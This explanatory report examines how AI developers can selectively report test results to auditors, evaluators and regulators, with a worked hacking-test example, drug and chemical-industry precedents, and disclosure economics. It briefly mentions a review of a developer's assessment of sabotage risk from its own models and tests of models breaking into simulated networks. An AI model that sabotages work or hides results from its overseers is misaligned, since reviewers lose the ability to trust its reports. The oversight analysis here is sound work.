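# Selective reporting to the auditors and regulators of AI systems

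## Who reviews AI systems and what they rely on

In the review of AI systems, selective reporting means giving a reviewer only a chosen part of what happened in testing or use, to support a conclusion that the whole would not. Developers, the companies that train these systems, are in a good position to do this because they run the training, keep the records and write most of what anyone else gets to read. A reviewer is anyone who checks a developer's system or its claims about that system, from an auditor on the company's payroll to a state agency. Most of the debate concerns "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

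A developer can rerun a test on a saved version of its model, read what the model wrote while working and question the engineer who built the test, but an outside reviewer usually can't. The access gap is the difference between what the developer and the reviewer can observe about a system, and it exists whether or not anyone wants to exploit it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) refers to an "inherent information deficit between industry and government".

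### Four kinds of reviewer

Internal audit is the reviewer closest to the records. It is a team within the company, or an outside firm hired for the job, that reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. Its task is to decide whether the company's own controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts those controls into three layers. For the model, an auditor would check whether the filters meant to block dangerous answers hold up under attack; for the systems around it, whether logging and access controls would catch misuse; and for governance, whether the company's safety rules have ever stopped or changed a release. Internal audit is supposed to have unrestricted access, but at AI developers it still seems to be more of a proposal than a practice. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence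 in late 2025 that assurance extended to company-wide governance.

Outside evaluators are organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. The developer sets their job, and that determines what they have to decide. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three such jobs in its account of member developers' practice. An assessor may check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the reasoning, test the same safety claim with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks, which does not involve checking a claim. In each case the developer's internal teams do the core assessment, and the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how deep they go. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are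 government bodies, but their testing of models before release also belongs in this category because developers take part voluntarily.

A statutory auditor is an auditor that the law requires a developer to hire. Illinois is the first US state to create this role, starting in 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Skadden describes an audit of the act's obligations in general, but DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of only one section, on "frontier AI frameworks", which are a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The quoted wording favours the narrower reading, under which the auditor would decide whether a company met its duties concerning its own safety protocols, not whether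 the model is safe.

A regulator has legal power over the developer and must decide both whether the company has broken the law and whether the law is any good. With a technology this new, the second decision may matter more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way of producing evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify what the companies claim. A regulator who sees only a favourable part of that evidence can misjudge both the company and the rules for everyone else.

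### Audits, evaluations and inspections

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. An evaluation usually means a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues define an audit more broadly, as a qualified party's systematic review of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, done to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

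Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. An evaluator can ask the model laboratory questions and score the answers. A basic test of this kind requires little from the developer beyond access to the model. An auditor starts from the claim and asks which tests support it, whether the questions measured weapon-making or just general microbiology, how the company scored the answers, and how it used the scores in deciding to release the model. Most of this information is in the developer's files.

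Both methods can miss problems. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a reviewer who examines only a test's design can't catch errors that appear when someone runs it. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call an abstraction error, where an audit's findings are right about the component examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. For example, a model might pass every test even though the company protects it poorly.

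In an inspection, the regulator decides what to look at, rather than the developer. Kolt and colleagues, writing in 2024, pointed to aviation regulators, who have authority to carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technologies, and saw nothing comparable for frontier AI. The state laws passed since then mostly require developers to write and submit reports, and Illinois also requires them to hire an auditor.

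### One model, from training to release

The records begin with the preparation of training data, when engineers filter out unwanted material and log what they removed. Training then produces checkpoints (saved versions of the model from particular moments), a change history for the training code and some early test results. Checkpoints matter to reviewers because a developer may test one version and release another, in which case the safety results apply to a model that nobody is using. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the tested and released versions cryptographically, which requires access to both.

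In the evaluation process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Each run can leave a transcript of the inputs, the model's outputs, its tool use and, where the developer keeps it, its written reasoning. Red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, leaves logs of each attack and response. The scores in a published table summarize these records and omit much of their detail. The Forum notes that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a result, as can settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A reviewer who has the score without the set-up can't tell whether such choices affected it.

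A developer's staff often use a model internally before its public release. This internal deployment produces alerts from monitoring software and records of the discussions in which staff decide whether an alert indicated a real problem. Outside evaluators used to miss much of this stage. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release, although some of the most severe risks may arise inside the company long before then.

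Legal definitions can also obscure the stage when a model is used only inside the company. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the company's employees use is not deployed. A separate duty covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

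Minutes of board and committee meetings document the decision to release a model, ideally including any objections. An auditor who reads the minutes in full can check whether a model was released while a documented safety concern was open. After release, the records include usage logs, security events and incident reports that analyze causes. These records can be lost even when nobody is hiding anything. In one of the sample findings that Gomez and colleagues invented to illustrate an audit report, a routine deletion schedule had erased key data before anyone investigated.

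### What reaches the reviewer

Little of this material travels in raw form. What usually arrives is a document.

| Document | Author | Usual readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | The public | Tests, risks and safeguards of a model |
| Safety framework | Developer | The public | Protocols for managing catastrophic risk |
| Risk report | Developer | The public, with a fuller version for some reviewers | The company's argument about how large a risk is |
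| Internal-use summary | Developer | State agency | Assessments of risk from internal deployment |
| Incident notice | Developer | State officials | An account of a safety incident |
| Written answers | Developer | The reviewer who asked | Replies on specific points |
| Review or audit report | Reviewer | The developer, often the public | Findings and recommendations |

An Illinois act requires large AI developers to produce something like a system card. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The summaries must be machine-readable to make the claims easier to verify.

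METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published in February 2026. The part it examined covers catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. The evidence listed in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes three items supplied by Anthropic itself: a copy of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Few reviewers get this much access. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, and that some system cards did not even name the evaluators involved.

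There are decent reasons for the developer to write the first account. It knows the system best, and it has secrets that most people would want it to keep. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues want far deeper access for auditors but agree that many details should stay confidential. They also doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do the auditing themselves.

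None of that helps a reader judge whether the account is complete. Brundage and colleagues believe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding.

### From voluntary paperwork to legal duties

Before 2025, the review of AI systems depended largely on developers' voluntary cooperation. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues surveyed the field and listed the forms of documentation in use, including data sheets, model cards (descriptions of a model's training, intended uses and test results) and system cards. Several leading developers had promised the US government that they would report what their systems could and couldn't do and let third parties look for vulnerabilities. Some had promised the UK government early access to models. An executive order from President Biden went further by requiring developers to give the government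 red-team results, at first for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and for some smaller biological models. The public knew little about failures. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered tangible harms from systems already in use and left out near misses.

In 2025, outside reviewers began to examine developers' arguments as well as their models. That October, METR published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Reviewers soon gained wider access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. By October 2026, six METR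 employees were working at Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

The law changed over the same period, though more slowly than the technology. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have agreed to follow, commits signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board. Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has obliged large developers to make their safety frameworks public and to tell the state about critical incidents. A similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, will apply from the start of 2027. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026. Two months later, California passed rules on who may audit AI systems, but Mondaq's *California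 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they do not require anyone to obtain an audit. According to Tam's *United States*, federal policy in late 2026 still relied mostly on voluntary safeguards. Congress had not passed the bills that would make audits and incident reports mandatory.

The Illinois act requires the developer to give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" to complete the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But an auditor can ask for a particular transcript only if she has reason to think it exists, and it is the developer who knows what is in the files. It is therefore unclear how reliable a reviewer's conclusion is when the developer selects the evidence.

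## What counts as selective reporting

A developer reports selectively when the evidence it sends supports a conclusion that everything it observed would not support. An omission is material if the missing information would have changed a competent reviewer's conclusion or next question. Every report leaves something out, and choosing what to send is not a fault in itself. A reviewer would probably learn less from every transcript of a month of testing than from a good summary.

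Every case of selective reporting involves a material omission, because otherwise the reported evidence and the full evidence would support the same conclusion. A material omission isn't always selective reporting, since a routine deletion schedule can delete material evidence that nobody chose to hide. Selective reporting requires a choice to leave something out, but not an intention to deceive. An engineer who drops a bad result because she is sure it was a glitch has made that choice, and she may sincerely believe her report's conclusion.

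The words "next question" widen the definition quite a lot. One odd score may not convince a reviewer that a model is dangerous, but it would probably lead her to ask for the transcripts, and she won't know to ask if she never hears of the score.

Medical researchers have written about a version of this problem since the 1950s. In *Reporting bias in medical research*, McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010) define reporting bias as reporting that depends on the "nature and direction" of the results. US rules treat some selective reporting as misconduct. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), falsification includes omitting data or results so that the record misrepresents the research. The current text, *Research misconduct* (2024), excludes honest error and differences of opinion. These rules apply to research that the US Public Health Service supports, so they wouldn't normally cover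 a company testing its own model.

### Five true reports of one test

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into simulated company networks. The developer's safety framework requires it to add safeguards before release if the model succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. The developer runs the test in five settings, which differ in the instructions, tools and time the model gets. The success rates are 12, 18, 22, 31 and 44 per cent, and the 44 comes from the setting with the most tools and time. Each report in the table is true.

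| Report | What a reviewer would wrongly infer | One sentence that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model succeeded on 22 per cent of tasks in our standard setting." | Other settings would give much the same score | "We tried four other settings, and the highest score was 44 per cent, above our limit." |
| "Across five settings the model averaged 25 per cent." | The model is comfortably below the limit | "With the most tools and time it scored 44 per cent, above our limit." |
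| "Scores in four settings ranged from 12 to 31 per cent." | The developer ran four settings | "A fifth setting gave 44 per cent, above our limit." |
| "The model stayed below the limit in four settings out of five." | The exception was marginal or artificial | "The exception, at 44 per cent, was the setting closest to how a serious attacker would work." |
| "We found no consistent evidence that the model exceeds the limit." | No score exceeded the limit | "One setting out of five exceeded it, at 44 per cent, and we have not repeated that test." |

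The average is the easiest of these to defend, since it uses all the data. Whether it misleads depends on what the limit is for. If the limit is about attackers, the highest score matters rather than the average, because an attacker can pick whichever setting works best. If the developer had committed to the average before running the test, it could fairly say that the model passed. It would still have to report the 44, because a competent reviewer would want to know why the score doubles when the model gets more help than in the standard setting. If the developer chose the average only after seeing the scores, it would need to tell the reviewer that too.

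### What selective reporting is not

Reporting the 44 as 34 would be lying. Selective reporting can be true in every word, which is one reason the law on misleading statements matters later in this report. The two can be hard to tell apart. In 1981 DuPont drafted answers for employees about C8, a chemical used in making Teflon, and one read, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, studied 39 internal documents from DuPont and 3M, the two main makers of this family of chemicals. They found that a company survey of eight pregnancies among DuPont workers had recorded two babies with birth defects. Eight pregnancies can't establish a cause, so DuPont's sentence may have been literally true, but it would hardly have reassured a worker who knew about the two babies.

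A summary is honest if it would not surprise a reviewer who later read everything behind it. A journal article on the painkiller celecoxib fails this test. According to McGauran and colleagues, it reported fewer stomach ulcers than with the comparison drugs after six months of treatment, although its authors already had twelve-month data showing no advantage.

A developer that has no test results isn't reporting selectively, because it has nothing to select from. Thin documentation often looks suspicious, but it may not be selective. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models for anyone to run. All but two had a model card, but only about three-quarters had fields specific to safety. How much a card covered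 depended mostly on which company wrote it and hardly at all on how popular the model was. A safety field may be empty because the developer hid a bad result, because nobody ran a test, or because nobody filled in the form, and counting fields can't distinguish these cases. Deliberately avoiding a test for fear of the result is arguably worse than selective reporting, but it is a different failing, because the developer has no result to leave out.

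Delayed reporting becomes selective reporting when someone makes a decision before the results arrive. A developer that passes on withheld results a month after the reviewer has signed off on the release has omitted them from the evidence for that decision. Medical researchers classify delay separately, as time lag bias.

Favourable framing presents accurate facts in a way that makes a result look better. It is tolerable as long as the reader can undo it. In a published trial of alosetron, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, the graphs showed relative differences in patients' pain scores, and the drug seemed to work. McGauran and colleagues report that when a researcher plotted the absolute scores from the files of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the points for drug and placebo almost coincided. Readers could not have drawn this second graph from the article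 alone.

### Four practices and their precedents

Selective reporting is one of several ways a company can hide a risk. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall sort these practices into four types, drawing on the history of industries such as tobacco, drugs and chemicals. Other researchers have documented cases that fit each type.

*Information generation* means influencing what research people do and how they do it. DuPont's physician reported in 1978 that elevated liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among employees working near Teflon as among other employees. According to Gaber and colleagues, the company then had two laboratories re-evaluate the tests. Their results showed the same trends, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive range and reported internally that there was no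 conclusive evidence of a health problem. This is much like choosing to report the average after seeing the five scores. Tobacco companies influenced research on a larger scale. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* recounts that from the 1950s Philip Morris and others used the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to do science that drew attention away from the harms of smoking.

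Selective reporting is a form of *information visibility*, which means controlling who sees the findings, inside the company and out. In April 2001 Merck's own analysis of two trials of its painkiller rofecoxib showed a significant increase in deaths. McGauran and colleagues report that Merck did not promptly disclose this to the FDA or publish it, and that the published articles called the drug "well tolerated". In 2006 Bayer gave reassuring safety data on aprotinin, a drug used in heart surgery, to an expert meeting that the FDA had convened, but left out further data suggesting a higher risk of death.

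These are single cases, but the same review includes a comparison covering a whole class of drugs. A team led by Turner matched 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the published literature. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51 per cent of all 74 positive. The FDA had the complete set of trials, but AI regulators may well see only a selection of results, as doctors reading the journals did.

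*Perceived information credibility* is how far people trust the evidence. In the 1980s tobacco companies created the supposedly independent Center for Indoor Air Research to mislead the public about passive smoking. A US federal court later found the industry guilty of a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public". Drug companies have published their own research under the names of academics. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes the first author of an article on another rofecoxib trial, who said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. The article left out some participants' deaths. In AI, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the companies facing regulation do much of the research that regulators would rely on. That gives them influence over the evidence, though it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

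*Information acknowledgment* concerns whether the company admits, even to itself, that a risk exists. By 1981 DuPont had decided to move female employees away from C8, and Gaber and colleagues found that it presented the change as a precaution without mentioning the birth defects. A decade later it maintained that it did not need to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because "no health hazards exist based on the information we have". Companies may also limit internal communication, on lawyers' advice, to mask what they know, a practice listed in *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021).

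Legg and colleagues found similar strategies in eight industries, but they looked for literature about corporate influence, so their review doesn't show how common these strategies are. The DuPont documents are also a selection, and come from a lawyer who sued the company. Turner's comparison is stronger evidence because it starts from a full list of trials. None of these precedents is evidence that AI developers behave the same way, and Ezell and Bucknall claim only that developers may have incentives to do so.

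They propose seven groups of policy options:

- improving scientific oversight
- altering the rules on liability and immunity
- externalising risk assessments, so that outsiders carry them out
- limiting confidentiality protections
- protecting people who report risks, such as whistleblowers
- expanding legal privileges
- mandating experimentation

Expanding legal privileges seems to work against limiting confidentiality, but the likely reason for having both is that a company may investigate a risk more willingly if nobody can use the findings against it in court. That would produce more research but make it less visible. Mandating experiments is the most direct way to address tests that a company would rather not run.

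### Hard cases

If the developer has run the test behind the 44 per cent result only once, on 100 tasks, the usual 95 per cent margin of error runs from about 35 to 54, so the model's true success rate could be below the limit. Repeating the test before alarming anyone seems reasonable, but demanding confirmation only of bad news is selection by direction. The 31 per cent result has a margin too, from about 23 to 41, and few developers would hold back a passing score until they had confirmed it.

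In a 1980 trial of the heart drug lorcainide, nine of the 49 patients who took it died, compared with one in the placebo group. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results stayed unpublished until 1993. Meanwhile, doctors widely prescribed related drugs, which later trials linked to higher mortality. McGauran and colleagues report that by 1993 the investigators thought earlier publication might have given a warning. An alarming result should therefore go to the reviewer promptly, marked "unconfirmed" and with a date for the repeat test. If the repeat gives a different result, the reviewer should get both.

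When a result would help attackers, a developer can publish part of it and withhold the rest. For example, the developer can report that a model found a way into a network, and how often, without revealing the method. The method isn't material to most readers. It may be material to a reviewer who has to judge whether a new safeguard blocks it, and in that case at least one trusted reviewer has to see it.

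A cancelled test is harder to fit under the definition. Selective reporting requires that the developer observed something, and a test called off because it might find something has no result. But the developer knows that it planned the test and dropped it. If it then writes "we found no evidence that the model can do this", it leaves out that nobody looked, which any competent reviewer would want to know. The developer can again fix this with one sentence: "We planned a test for this and did not run it." It owes the reviewer that sentence even if it cancelled the test for lack of money, because its motive affects how much blame it deserves but not whether the reviewer needs the information.

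Finally, a reviewer may never have asked. A developer that tells someone nothing is not reporting selectively, because it has not given her a misleading part of the results. But once the developer offers an account of its hacking tests, that account must not mislead, whether or not anyone questions it. A careless reviewer who doesn't ask how many settings there were shares the blame, but the four-setting report was misleading before she read it.

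### When withholding is justified

Developers have serious reasons to withhold some information. A full account of how testers defeated a safeguard would also show others how to defeat it. Transcripts from real use contain the private conversations of people who never agreed to let outsiders read them. Early findings are often wrong, and staff who expect every rough note to reach a regulator may stop writing notes. Reviewers also have limited time. Someone with three weeks to read 100,000 transcripts could easily miss the one that matters, and a developer could hide a bad result by sending everything. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, sensibly warned that governments that confuse different kinds of information channel may design channels too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight.

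The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in 2024, include a version of this case. The companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They said that they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) considers how this could work before a training run. For instance, a company could say publicly whether it considers its data-centre security sufficient and give its government the specific measures. He doubts that this would be much of a burden, because companies already have the information and writing it up costs little compared with training.

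The commercial argument against openness is the weakest of these arguments. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that technology companies long made the same objection in computer security, and that openness spread anyway, apparently without crippling the industry. It is not yet clear how far the two debates will diverge, so the parallel may not be exact.

All these reasons justify withholding information from the public better than from a reviewer who has agreed to keep secrets, whatever her contract says about trade secrets. They also don't justify an omission when nobody can see that something is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission, and suggests that evaluators could state whether redactions are material to their conclusions. Readers can then discount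 the report accordingly. The fact that findings are preliminary no longer justifies withholding them once someone relies on the account to approve a release.

One check for selective reporting is whether the developer would have withheld the same information if the model had done better. A developer that publishes the details of tests its model passes but calls the details of failed tests sensitive is choosing what to keep secret based on the results. The check is less reliable for details of attack methods, because a method that works is more dangerous to describe than one that doesn't. It is more reliable for the existence and size of a result, which seldom help an attacker much.

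### Answering questions and volunteering information

A duty to answer truthfully would be easy to impose and would spare reviewers a flood of information, but a reviewer, like the auditor in Illinois, would have to know what to ask. If she asks how the model scored in the standard setting, "22 per cent" is a complete and truthful answer. If she asks whether any test exceeded the limit, she learns of the 44 per cent score, but she can ask that only about dangers she has thought of. She could also ask whether there is anything else she would want to know, but requiring a truthful answer to that question would amount to requiring the developer to volunteer information.

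The public institute that evaluates medicines for Germany's health insurers knew of 16 trials of the antidepressant reboxetine, with at least 4,600 patients, but could analyse data on only about 1,600 of them. Because it knew the other data existed, it could ask the manufacturer, Pfizer, for them. Pfizer refused, but after wide publicity it handed over most of the study reports, and the institute's verdict changed from "no statement possible" to "no benefit proven". In a similar dispute over another antidepressant, mirtazapine, the extra data changed nothing, according to McGauran and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies could have known in advance whether the missing data would change the verdict. The institute at least knew which trials had been run, while reviewers of AI systems often don't have a list of the tests.

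The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to report substantial risks without being asked. This duty did not stop DuPont from withholding unfavourable studies for years, and the evidence emerged because of a private lawsuit. But the duty allowed the EPA to pursue DuPont in 2004 for failing to report, and the company settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million of environmental projects. If the law had only required companies to answer questions, the EPA would first have had to ask DuPont about the risks.

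One problem with a duty to volunteer information is that the developer judges what is material, and may judge in its own favour. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed with the US financial regulator and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. Some of those companies may have had good news, so the figure doesn't prove that they hid anything. Strauss and colleagues want the regulator to define a material AI risk, which would at least leave companies less room to judge in their own favour. The duty could also discourage companies from looking for risks, since they needn't report what they haven't found.

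Developers should therefore have to volunteer material results as well as answer questions truthfully, and governments should require the most important tests so that developers gain nothing by avoiding them. Developers should also give the reviewer a short list of every test they planned or ran, including the ones they abandoned. The list would reveal few secrets and wouldn't overwhelm the reviewer. In the hacking example, it would have five lines, and a reviewer who had been told about one setting would know to ask about the other four.

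## When leaving results out pays

AI developers can benefit from leaving results out because several premises of the economic argument that companies will disclose everything voluntarily fail for AI. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that, under those premises, a company reveals everything if its audience assumes the worst about anything left out. Economists call this "unravelling". If it held for AI, a duty to volunteer results would be unnecessary.

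### Why silence can look like the worst result

Grossman imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted them, and the seller is allowed to be vague but not to lie. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, she should conclude the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so prints the exact number.

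The same reasoning works for safety results. Suppose every developer runs a safety test that gives a score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), with every score equally likely. The reviewer can check any published score, and she rates each silent developer at the average score of all the silent ones. If only developers scoring above 0.9 publish, the silent ones average 0.45, so any silent developer above 0.45 would do better by publishing. Once they have published, the remaining silent developers average about 0.22, so everyone above 0.22 publishes and the average falls to about 0.11. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has published.

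*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, applies the same argument to students deciding whether to reveal their grades. Smith proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody would gain by acting differently. Milgrom called the situation a persuasion game, and one of his examples is a company that selects data to influence its regulator.

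### Which premises fail for AI

Grossman and Milgrom both assume that the company can't lie and that a published result is very easy to check. Grossman's example is a diamond seller who guarantees the weight of a stone. In AI, only some reviewers can check results that easily. A reviewer with an ordinary user's access may be unable to reproduce a score that depended on internal tools or settings. Still, lying about a score is risky when the company's own staff know the true one, so the assumption that the company can't lie is probably not the weakest premise.

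The weakest assumption is that the reviewer knows the result exists. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom goes further and assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he admits is an extreme form of verification. Reviewers of AI systems can rarely verify such a statement, since they often have no list of the tests that were run.

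Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The seller then reports his best results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one he reported. In the case of the hacking report that left out the fifth setting, a reviewer who knew of that setting would assume a score of at least 31 per cent, the worst result reported, and she would be right, but a reviewer who didn't know of it would make no such assumption. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the seller has, but he did not pursue it.

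Everyone must also agree on which results are good. Milgrom's salesman earns a commission that rises with sales, so anything that impresses the buyer helps him. But a high score on a hacking test would worry a regulator and might well impress an investor, or a customer who wants a security tool. If a developer withholds its hacking score, an outsider can't tell whether it was too high for the regulator or too low for the customers.

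Finally, the reviewer must be sceptical and free to act on it. Many readers of a system card won't notice that anything is missing. A shopper who distrusts an unlabelled box can leave it on the shelf, but a regulator usually needs legal grounds to act and may not be able to treat a missing result as a failed test. An evaluator invited by the developer can express doubt but can't stop a release.

### When reviewers can't tell silence from ignorance

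Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't be sure a manager has any such information. An uninformed manager can't prove his ignorance, so a manager with bad news can withhold it and pass for uninformed.

To see how this works, keep the safety test with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, but suppose that a developer holds a result only with probability q. The reviewer knows q, but when a developer is silent she can't tell whether it has a result. Developers publish scores above some cut-off, T, and withhold scores below it. The silent developers are then a mixture:

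- developers without a result, who make up 1 − q of the total and whose models would have scored 1/2 on average
- developers with a result below T, who make up qT of the total and whose scores average T/2

The reviewer's estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average:

estimate = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

A developer that scored exactly T must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it a rating of T, and staying silent, which earns it this estimate. Setting the two equal and clearing the fraction gives:

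qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

The positive solution is the cut-off:

T = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

If q is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and T is 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no result and another 25 withhold a score below 1/3. The untested models would average 1/2 and the withheld scores average 1/6, so the reviewer rates every silent developer at 1/3. A developer that scored 0.1 gains a lot by withholding its score. The developers with no result are worse off, because she rates them at 1/3 when their models would average 1/2.

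| Chance that a developer has a result (q) | Cut-off (T) | Publish, per 100 developers | Withhold, per 100 developers | Silent developers that are withholding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 1/11 | 90 | 9 | 90% |

A law that requires testing raises q and so lowers the cut-off, but only slowly, because the cut-off depends on the square root of the share of developers without a result. Even when 96 per cent of developers have tested, those with the worst sixth of scores still do better by withholding them. A partly enforced law can increase the number of withheld results. When q rises from 0.50 to 0.75, withheld results rise from 21 to 25 per 100 developers, although published results rise much more.

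Since q is the reviewer's belief that a test took place, a duty to test does little if she can't confirm that the developer ran the test. If she knows that a particular test took place, q is 1 for that test and the unravelling argument applies again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a contract term that would have some of this effect. The developer could block publication of an evaluator's findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. A reader who saw the dates but no findings would know that findings existed, though the developer might have blocked them to protect a secret rather than to hide a bad result.

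One argument for letting developers withhold results is that it gives them a reason to test. With q at 0.75, a developer that has a result averages a rating of 5/9, because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one. A developer without a result gets 1/3. If a law required developers to publish whatever they found but did not require them to test, the reviewer would know that a silent developer had not tested and would rate it at 1/2. Developers that tested would also average 1/2, so testing would cost money without raising their average rating. Real developers have other reasons to test, such as wanting to know whether their product works. Even so, the calculation supports requiring tests as well as disclosure.

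### When publishing is costly

In 1983 Verrecchia explained why a company might withhold a result even when no one doubts that it has one. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, attributes Verrecchia's finding to the cost of disclosure, which leads a manager to publish only results above a threshold.

Suppose every developer has a score and publishing costs c, measured on the same scale. If developers with scores below T stay silent, the reviewer rates them at T/2. Publishing would raise the rating of a developer at the cut-off from T/2 to T, and this gain must equal the cost, so T = 2c. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody publishes. At a cost of 0.1, developers with scores below 0.2 stay silent. The reviewer knows this and rates them correctly on average, but she can't tell which of their models are mediocre and which are terrible.

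The two explanations reinforce each other. The cut-off is 0.33 when q is 0.75 and there is no cost, and 0.2 when the cost is 0.1 and there is no doubt about testing. It rises to about 0.44 when q is 0.75 and the cost is 0.1.

Smith suggests that costs are the more likely reason for silence when a company clearly has the information, and that Dye's account fits better when outsiders can't tell whether it does, as with some research at drug companies. Reviewers of AI probably face both situations. Outsiders assume a developer has run the popular public benchmarks, but few would know about a new test its staff designed for an unfamiliar danger.

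Some harms of publishing are specific to AI. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing the exact prompts used to test safeguards could make misuse easier. It would also spoil the benchmark, because nobody could be sure that later models had not been trained on the prompts. The paper recommends publishing aggregate results and giving the detailed evidence to authorised reviewers and affected organisations. Neither reason applies much to the score itself, where the harm usually comes from what happens after publication.

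### What a bad result costs an AI developer

The way AI companies do business creates several incentives of the kind Ezell and Bucknall warn about, but outsiders can't easily tell how strongly these incentives affect any particular company.

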